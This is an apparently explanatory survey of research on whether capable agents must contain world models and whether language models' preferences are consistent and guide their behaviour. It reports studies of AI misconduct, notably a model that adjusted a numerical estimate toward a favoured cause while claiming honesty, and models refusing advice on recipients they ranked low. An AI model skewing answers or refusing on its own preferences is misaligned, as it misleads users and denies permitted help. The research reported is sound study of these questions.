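When P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07, for an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1. For an agent with n = 1,001 and δ = 0.9, it is at most √(0.5/100), also about 0.07. The second agent may do only a tenth as well as the best agent, but its model must be about as accurate as the first agent's because its goals are ten times as long.

A goal of depth 1,001 involves 500 attempts. If P is 0.5, nearly all runs of 500 attempts have between 215 and 285 successes, and the chance of 215 or fewer is about one in a thousand. An agent that bet on 215 or fewer would do about a thousandth as well as the best agent, but even δ = 0.9 requires it to do at least a tenth as well. On very long goals, almost every wrong bet is very unlikely to succeed, so an agent that meets this requirement can't be far wrong about P.

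For near-optimal agents, the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n. But an agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth beyond 200 barely reduced the error further, presumably because the remaining error came from what the agents themselves had not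 learned.

These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. Only the proof supports the claim that a model-free agent would form one.

### Immediate goals and the road-following vehicle

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem in the same paper shows that no other procedure would help. If every goal is to be in one of certain states at the next step, even a policy that is optimal for all such goals puts no limits on any transition probability.

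If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An outsider therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether the restart probability is 1% or 99%. At most, an agent's choices show which actions are at least as good as others. For example, an agent with two restart buttons needs to know which one works more often, but not how often either works.

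Brooks's road-following vehicle is close to this case. It had one task, and it could keep correcting its steering by looking at the road. Nothing in the theorems suggests that it needed a model of the road. A vehicle choosing between two routes, each with ferries that might not run, would have to weigh the probabilities along the whole of each route.

The result depends on each goal being one that the agent either achieves or doesn't. The factory agent also decides one morning at a time, but it has to compare the cost of an inspection with the cost of a breakdown. It needs to know whether the chance of a fault is above 10%, and if the costs varied enough, it would need to know the exact chance. That is how the 2024 theorem can recover probabilities from single decisions.

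### Goals, changes and counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Transition probabilities are all it needs for any goal that it pursues by running and stopping the machine. But if the fault and the warning light appear in the same time step, those probabilities don't show which one causes the other, and the agent would need to know that if an electrician rewired the light. (If the agent can unplug the light itself, the effects of unplugging are among the transition probabilities, and a competent agent has to know them.)

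*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that counterfactuals are even harder to recover. For example, a machine might have two levers and a hidden coin that lands heads half the time. In one version, either lever starts the machine when the coin lands heads. In the other, the left lever starts it on heads and the right lever starts it on tails. Each lever starts the machine half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are identical.

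Now suppose the agent pulls the left lever and the machine starts, which means the coin landed heads. The right lever would also have worked in the first version, but not in the second. An agent could be perfect at every goal involving these levers without having any information about whether the right lever would have worked. If the machine has no randomness, knowing what each action leads to is enough to tell.

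### Failing on average

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent meets its success threshold on all the goals and never chooses at random. Most real agents fail some goals completely, and many choose partly at random. Nayebi proved a version that allows both, using the agent's average regret.

For a single either-or goal, regret is the probability that the agent picks the worse alternative, multiplied by the fraction of the best possible chance of success that it loses by doing so. If the alternatives have a 75% and a 25% chance of success, picking the worse one loses two-thirds of the best chance, so an agent whose regret is at most 0.1 can pick it at most 15% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent could always pick the worse one and have a regret of only about 0.04. The proof therefore relies on goals whose alternatives have very different chances, because choices between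 nearly equal ones are weak evidence of what the agent knows.

With average regret, the limit on the average error has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the other is proportional to the regret and stays the same however long the goals are. Low average regret still requires a good model. But an agent could do perfectly on a tenth of the goals and fail the rest entirely, for an average regret of 0.9, without knowing anything about the transitions in the goals it failed. So the claim that a frequently failing agent needs an accurate model holds only if its failures are spread out, with at least some success on every goal.

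### Hidden states and memory

In most real environments, the agent can't see everything. A factory agent sees a light and a temperature, but not the worn bearing affecting them. The 2025 proof fails in such environments because the chances of the two alternatives depend on a mix of hidden states that look the same to the agent. Environments with different hidden workings could look identical on every goal up to a given depth.

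Nayebi avoids this problem by asking what the agent can predict about its future observations rather than about the hidden states. Suppose the light is off on two mornings, but the machine was serviced last week in one case and last year in the other. If the best bets about what the agent will see next differ clearly between the two histories, an agent with low average regret must distinguish them in its memory. The theorem therefore shows that the agent needs memory that works like a belief about the hidden state, but it does not recover the hidden state's transition probabilities.

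Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that must work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments bring an agent to the same visible state but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. They also note that in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

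Suppose two machines look identical when they stall, but one needs the left lever and the other the right. Earlier in the shift, the sound of the motor gave away which machine it was. The theorem gives a lower limit on how different the agent's memories of the two machines must be, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (no overlap). If we ignore any discount for delay, the limit is

1 − 2 × (shortfall) / (chance of reaching the stall × cost of the wrong lever)

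The shortfall is how much less value the agent gets than the best policy. Suppose that the shortfall is at most 50, that any near-optimal agent reaches the stall at least half the time, and that pulling the wrong lever there reduces the value by 1,000. The difference is then at least 1 − 2 × 50/500 = 0.8. If both machines were equally common, someone who read only the agent's memory could tell which one it was facing at least 90% of the time.

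If a harness deleted the notes about the motor, even a very skilled model could not choose the right lever on both machines.

An agent can remember which machine it is facing without having a model of either one, for example by storing the note "left lever". Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second theorem, which assumes that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of extra test goals. These goals are chosen so that the value of an action equals a prediction about the next state. An outsider can then use the agent's memory to reconstruct approximately what each action would do next. This result depends heavily on the assumption, because a memory that can value all the test goals already contains the predictions. The first theorem assumes less about the memory and is more informative.

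### What follows for real agents

The 2025 theorem applies to a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can always return to an earlier state. A factory may not meet these conditions, because its machines wear out and an agent that wrecks one may be unable to restore it. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in more realistic environments would face stricter limits, but the theorem does not establish this.

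The theorem shows that any agent this competent must contain a world model in the sense that someone with access to its policy could work out the transition probabilities. It does not show that the agent consults those probabilities or plans ahead. A vast table listing the right first move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, though most people would not call looking up a move planning.

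Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from an agent's choices, but these are the agent's beliefs and may be wrong. The 2025 theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in that environment. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent's choices only have to be good according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

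The theorems also imply that if some part of the world is too complicated to learn, or there is too little data to learn it from, no agent can guarantee success at long tasks there on the first attempt. It has to learn as it goes, only as fast as it can act and observe. This seems to me the most useful consequence for developers, since training an agent without an explicit model doesn't avoid the problem.

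These theorems don't show that any existing language model has a good world model. They assume competence across a whole family of goals or changes, which is a much stronger condition than success at one kind of task. In an experiment with simulated orbits, a network predicted the paths of planets well without learning the law of gravity. To apply the 2025 bound to a language model, an examiner would have to measure the model's failure rate on either-or goals of known depth. That requires knowing the best possible chance of success on each goal, which the examiner can calculate only in an environment whose probabilities they already know, such as one they invented for the test that is unfamiliar to the model.

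## Do a language model's choices fit one consistent ranking?

Researchers usually test a language model's preferences by making it choose between two written descriptions, repeating this for thousands of pairs, and trying to arrange all the descriptions on one scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded from such a test that large models have consistent preferences and that these emerge as models grow. Stricter tests in 2026 found many choices that don't fit a single ranking, although the models' choices overall are far from random.

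### From forced choices to scores

Researchers call this method forced choice because the model has to pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues showed models pairs of statements such as "You receive a kayak" and "You receive $10", asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model that always answers "A" would otherwise seem to prefer whichever option came first. Such a model picks each option half the time when the results are averaged over both orders, so it looks indifferent.

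The next step is to turn win rates into scores. For this, researchers use random utility models, which treat noisy choice as economists do, by adding a random amount to each option's utility. With only two options, the most common version becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Here the scores sᵢ and sⱼ are the utilities divided by the noise level τ. The gap between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the win rate to the loss rate.

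Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse 73% of the time, and the horse over $10 also 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap in each pair is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If $10 has a score of 0, the horse has 1 and the kayak has 2. These scores predict that the model will pick the kayak over $10 about 88% of the time. If it actually does so 60% of the time, the ranking still gives the more common choice in every pair, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit all three rates. If it does so 40% of the time, the more common choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them.

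Mazeika and colleagues used an older version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the random amounts follow a bell curve:

P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Here μ is an option's average score, σ is the size of its noise, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If σ is the same for every option, the formula predicts that the kayak will beat $10 about 89% of the time, almost the same as Bradley–Terry. But σ can also differ between options, so the formula can describe a model whose choices are noisier for kayaks than for horses.

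With hundreds of options, there are far more win rates than scores. Researchers find the scores that best fit the win rates, then check how well those scores predict choices left out of the fitting.

### How a good fit can hide disorder

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the most capable, on choices between 500 outcomes ranging from small gifts to an asteroid impact. They drew groups of three outcomes at random and measured how often a model's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. The models' rate fell sharply with size, to below 1% in the largest. Scores fitted to the choices also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately in larger models.

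Two further results supported this conclusion. Larger models came closer than smaller ones to valuing a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average value of its prizes. A simple formula applied to the numbers inside a model could also predict how it would rank outcomes, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

These results are good evidence of a broad ranking, but they don't rule out a lot of disorder within it. For example, a model could rank all 500 outcomes but, when two are within 25 places of each other, pick a winner arbitrarily and stick to it. This would affect about 10% of pairs. The model would still look almost perfectly coherent, because the ranking would predict 95% of its choices between random pairs and only about 0.4% of random groups of three would form a cycle.

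Outcomes picked at random usually differ greatly in desirability, and almost any system that has learned from human writing will rank a free horse above an asteroid impact. A harder test would compare outcomes that are similarly desirable.

### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar built such a test in *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026). If a model prefers A to B, and someone then improves A, the model should still prefer A to B. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and removed those that can't vary by degree, such as policies that either pass or don't. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-tier "ladder" with the original in the middle. Its instructions gave the example of a generator that goes from poor quality to excellent. After people and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, 100 remained.

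The researchers then compared every tier with the same 30 unrelated statements, repeating each comparison 10 times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how the win rate against one statement changed over seven tiers. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the tier rises. For example, a curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails because it dips at the fifth tier.

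The models mostly agreed with the order of the ladders, picking the better of two tiers on the same ladder in 91% to 99% of direct comparisons, depending on the model. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster found that all 12 of their models favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk in every comparison. So models can recognise an improvement, but they have difficulty comparing the improved option with something else.

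Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 59.5% of curves passed on average. An agent that tossed a coin for every choice would pass about 0.2% of them. The table shows results for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. A "clear rise" means that the Jonckheere–Terpstra test found a statistically significant upward trend in the curve.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear rise, reasoning off | Clear rise, reasoning on |
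|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Coherence did not consistently increase with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed the test on 60% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

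Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal but barely helped Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The token limits when reasoning also differed, with 150 or 200 for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the others.

Most failures were dips in a curve that otherwise moved in one direction. The closest-fitting curve that never changed direction explained an average of 93% of the variation in win rates. Knowing the tier also helped to predict left-out choices for 95% of the ladders. These measures diverged widely for a version of GLM-4.5 with no post-training. Knowing the tier helped to predict its choices on 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of its curves never fell.

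A weakness of the strict score is that a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50% at every tier and pass on all 3,000 curves. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict score but the smallest share of clear rises, and its average curve is nearly flat. A flat curve is sometimes right, since even an excellent generator should lose to a cure for a disease. But reasoning reduced the share of clear rises in all six models, so part of the gain in the strict score may come from choices that stopped responding to the tier.

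### How much could be chance?

Suppose that in the long run a model would pick the fourth tier 50% of the time and the fifth tier 55% of the time. With only 20 trials of each, the fifth tier would win fewer trials than the fourth almost a third of the time. A curve has six steps like this, so a coherent model with weak preferences could easily fail by chance. Ajayi and colleagues describe a way to estimate this risk by repeatedly simulating each curve from its observed win rates. However, their main score counts every dip, however small.

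However, they ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always outputs its most probable next token. Repeating a question at this setting usually gives the same answer, and the researchers report that most win rates were near 0 or 100%. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. (It also means that 20 trials contain much less information than 20 independent answers, so the test for a clear rise is probably too generous.)

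Chance differences in wording could also decide close choices, because each tier is a different sentence. Asking the same question 20 times doesn't average out these effects. To do that, the researchers would need several wordings of each tier.

The ladders may also have flaws. In one check, GPT-5.5 looked for steps that changed something other than the intended quality. Of the 146 candidate ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers let the inconclusive ones through to the remaining checks.

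Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the probabilities that a model gave to the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers. Each question described violations of two moral principles and asked which was worse. The seven principles, which included loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being, made 21 pairs. The researchers presented six sets of violations, from severe to mild, each in two orders, to five models without reasoning. This produced 60 sets of choices.

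In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in all 21 pairs. Coin tosses would do this about 0.2% of the time, so the models were not choosing at random. But the other 24 sets contained cycles that sampling noise could not have caused. GPT-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. When the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every choice, only 8 of the 60 sets passed, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

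### Order and wording

Buchanan and Foster asked their models to choose between two identical investments. An unbiased model would split its choices evenly, but most, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the same label nearly every time. This habit does no harm here, because the two investments are the same.

Mazeika and colleagues think that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their data, treating such choices as ties helped the fitted scores predict held-out choices across a wide range of models. If they are right, an order effect shows only that a model has no strong preference between those two options, not that it lacks preferences altogether.

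The moral rankings suggest that the order of the options can affect a model's choices more than this. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two options in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of cycles changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

A habit of picking the first option could cause this kind of reversal. If the questions always list fairness before loyalty, and loyalty before authority, a model that picks the first option will appear to rank them in that order. Swapping the options will reverse the ranking. Such a model would pass a transitivity test in either order without weighing any moral principle.

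Averaging over both orders removes this problem but can produce a ranking that matches none of the data behind it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. Physical harm was the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets, and the researchers call it an artefact.

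That may be too harsh, since an average can reveal a weak tendency that the details of each question obscure. An average ranking helps predict what a model will tend to choose over many situations, but it doesn't show that the model applies that ranking in any particular one. The agreement between models may also have a simple cause: in every set, people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty.

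Changes in wording seem to matter less for broad rankings. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed them after long stretches of code. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the model's scores stayed strongly correlated across these versions. But a correlation over many outcomes can stay high even when outcomes ranked next to each other swap places.

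### Several rankings in one model

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A language model learns from text by millions of people who disagree, so it might switch between rankings from one answer to the next.

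*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US cities by population, and atoms by half-life, with 50 items of each kind.

They began with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then

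P(i over k) ≥ max( P(i over j), P(j over k) )

In other words, i must beat k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. If the kayak beats the horse 73% of the time and the horse beats $10 80% of the time, the kayak must beat $10 at least 80% of the time. Choices from a single ranking meet this condition if the noise is independent and equally large for every option.

One violation came from a dilemma about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

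Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain such cases by simulating choices from a single noisy ranking and counting the violations. The real models produced more violations than the simulations, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. The excess varied widely. The average shortfall in win rates, beyond what noise would produce, was typically about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

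The Thurstone formula allows some options to have more noise than others, so a model can fail this test and still have a single ranking. Suppose the kayak has an average score of 1.2, the horse 1 and $10 a score of 0, and the noise is 2 for the kayak but only 0.5 for the others. The kayak then beats the horse 54% of the time and the horse beats $10 92% of the time, but the kayak beats $10 only 72% of the time, which breaks the condition. A cycle, like the one with the athlete, is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because any version of the formula can produce one only by chance.

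Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the model in effect draws ranking k with probability πₖ, and then either tosses a coin, with probability αₖ, or follows the Bradley–Terry rule with that ranking's scores:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(sⱼₖ − sᵢₖ)) ]

A mixture has many more adjustable numbers than a single ranking, so it will always fit the data used for fitting at least as well. A fair comparison therefore uses pairs left out of the fitting. On those pairs, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most combinations of model and task. It helped most with moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations.

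This is decent evidence that a single ranking doesn't fully describe a model's choices, but having several rankings can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, the method found one ranking, yet the model still had more violations than noise would produce. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it found the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. That estimate is close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method became less reliable when there really were five.

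A ranking also doesn't have to represent a set of values. The same DeepSeek model placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it is hard to describe as a disagreement about values.

Wasson and colleagues also tested for mixtures, but they asked whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce a model's probabilities exactly. One requirement is

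P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

If every ranking in the mixture puts x above y and y above z, they all also put x above z. A model that always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time, therefore fits no mixture of rankings. Of the 60 sets, 13 fitted a mixture, while 36 fitted a single ranking in the looser sense that it matched the more probable choices.

The two studies tested different models and set different standards, since a mixture of rankings can predict choices better than one ranking without fitting them exactly. Part of the difference in results may also arise because Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders. In the moral study, no mixture fitted any of Gemini's 12 sets of answers, but one fitted their average. Some of the apparent multiple rankings may therefore come from combining answers to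 questions that were presented differently.

### Distances as well as order

Some claims about models' values depend on how far apart outcomes are in value, as well as on their ranking. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted scores that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This exchange rate is only as reliable as the distances between the scores.

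Buchanan and Foster tested whether such distances are stable by adding a third investment that was worse than both of the original two. This should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original investments over the other. On their scale, 1 means the odds stayed the same and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The models' averages ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models did worse only on the test with identical investments. The scale favours models with weak preferences, though, and Llama 3.1 8B responded less to risk and return than any other open model in the study. The bad option usually changed how strongly a model preferred one investment without changing which one it preferred. It could change the choice only when the two were nearly equal.

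Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested differences in value between options, measured in dollars. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others described two items with prices and asked how much one price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

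The answers to both kinds of question should agree. Suppose a model judges that the person would pay up to $300 for one hotel room, which costs $200, and up to $260 for another, which costs $190. The first room is then worth $100 more than its price to that person, and the second $70 more, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers $80 when asked directly how much cheaper it would have to be, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

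Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question, and averaging repeated answers did not remove them. The judgments were about someone else's preferences, so they don't show what the models themselves would choose. But the inconsistencies matter for any agent that shops or books travel for a user, because its decision could depend on how its software phrases the question.

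### Options that the model has no view on

None of these tests let a model say it had no preference, so an arbitrary choice can look like a firm preference. The ladders help because they work like the small-bonus test for gaps in an agent's preferences, with a better version of the same option as the bonus. If a model can't rank the fourth tier against some statement, it may still pick either one even after a slight improvement to that tier.

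Suppose a model has no view on how three neighbouring tiers compare with a statement, and picks a winner arbitrarily each time. In four of the eight possible patterns of wins and losses, the win rate falls from one tier to the next, so the curve would fail half the time even though the model never chose something it liked less. A failed curve may therefore show that the model's ranking is incomplete rather than that its preferences are cyclic. Incompleteness would be less worrying, because it need not expose an agent to money pumps.

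This would explain why most curves rise overall but dip along the way, since a large enough improvement would move an option out of the range where the model has no preference. It might also explain why results were worse on some subjects. With reasoning off, an average of 38% of curves passed on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues point out that people disagree more about freedom and religion, so the training text contains more conflicting views on them. But the comparison uses only three ladders for personal freedom, one for religion, and four for life and species.

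Researchers could test the explanation by adding "no preference" as a third answer. If gaps cause the dips, models should choose that answer mostly at the tiers where their win rates now go up and down.

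## Do stated preferences guide behaviour and last through long tasks?

A forced choice shows how a model ranks two outcomes. If that ranking acts as a motive, it also changes what the model does when it isn't being asked for its preferences, for example by making it work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. A bad ranking is then dangerous. Otherwise, even a perfectly consistent ranking is little help in predicting what an agent will pursue.

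### Working for a preferred reward

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work for rewards they prefer. They used forced choices to rank outcomes for each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by country, religion or animal species. Scores fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, most preferences were sensible, such as saving elephants over cockroaches, but the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

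Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. The model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces, in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

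Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred reward won about half the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for it. The table, which leaves out ties, also shows the results of changing other parts of the prompt.

| First piece | Second piece | First piece won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward | Dispreferred reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
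| Preferred reward | Standard reward (healthcare at a children's hospital) | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Standard reward, plus an instruction to try hard | Standard reward | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

### Why a preferred reward might make no difference

The instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better for a preferred reward. The instruction made reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred reward added about 2 words.

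A bigger gap in value between the two rewards did not raise the win rate, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no reward. This suggests that the result wasn't due to the rewards being too similar in value. The interval includes an advantage of up to 3.6 percentage points over chance, compared with nearly 27 for the instruction to try hard.

The models may not have believed the sponsor's promise. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they had clearly read the promise and responded to it, which is some evidence that they believed it. But post-training teaches models to hold back from harmful requests, and the mention of a harmful cause could trigger that habit even in a model that did not expect the sponsor to pay. Researchers could test belief more directly by entering a model in a series of competitions and letting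 it see whether the sponsor pays.

Post-training might also stop a real preference from affecting the work, because developers reward models for being helpful whoever benefits. A good surgeon similarly operates with the same care on a patient she dislikes. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that a ranking can predict a model's choices very well and still have no visible effect on the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost.

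### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined whether models' preferences affect several kinds of behaviour. They tested five unnamed frontier models, with reasoning kept to a minimum. Each model ranked 72 possible donation recipients. The researchers then compared this ranking with the model's behaviour in separate conversations, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

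When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the models' advice matched their preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. This is limited evidence that preferences guide behaviour, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. A more interesting result is that models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences. But the preferences may not have caused the refusals, since controversy about a recipient could lead to both a low rank and more refusals.

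The effect mostly disappeared when the models had a task to do. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, preferences made no detectable difference, but these tests covered only ten recipients per model, and the researchers warn that they could have missed a small effect.

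### Choosing a task or an answer

Preferences influence behaviour more when a model can act on them simply by choosing. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model could do a batch of small jobs or a batch twice as long. The models were more likely to pick the short batch when the jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when they were creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. When choosing between questions to answer, more capable models also had fewer cycles (such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A), although this trend was weaker without the six models that strongly favoured options in one position.

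Preferences can also affect an answer that should have nothing to do with them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate as accurately as possible the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, with assurances along the way that it was being honest.

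In another test, models had to pick a leisure activity at random for a group of friends. Several tended to pick activities they had rated highly in a separate conversation, but this bias disappeared when they could use a coin-flipping tool.

Betley and colleagues also tested effort by asking models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always failed, and counting the attempts before the model gave up. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the two lower figures could be due to chance.

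These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and Ackerman, but the tasks differ in what a model must do to act on a preference. A model can help a good cause in the giraffe bet just by giving a different number, and it can keep trying to send money just by calling the tool again. To win a writing competition, it has to write better, and the prompt contains no instructions for doing so. The two studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

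A model's questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to even its simple choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such answers to predict models' choices in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would take for itself.

### Which preferences have to last

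An agent gets its current goal from a prompt, usually the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It also has preferences from training, which it brings to every task. The experiments on rewards concern preferences from training, while most experiments on long tasks concern goals from prompts.

A general agent needs to keep its prompted goal for as long as the goal applies, and drop it when someone with the authority to change it does so. Many of its other preferences could be vague or changeable without harm. For example, a factory agent that can't decide which animal species to save first can still look after its machine. But a general agent also needs a lasting disposition to pursue the goals it receives, within the limits its developers set. That disposition has to come from training, because a prompt has no effect on a model that isn't already inclined to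 follow it.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

"Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every stock served one of these goals at the expense of the other. News stories and messages from stakeholders argued for the opposite goal but never ordered the agent to change.

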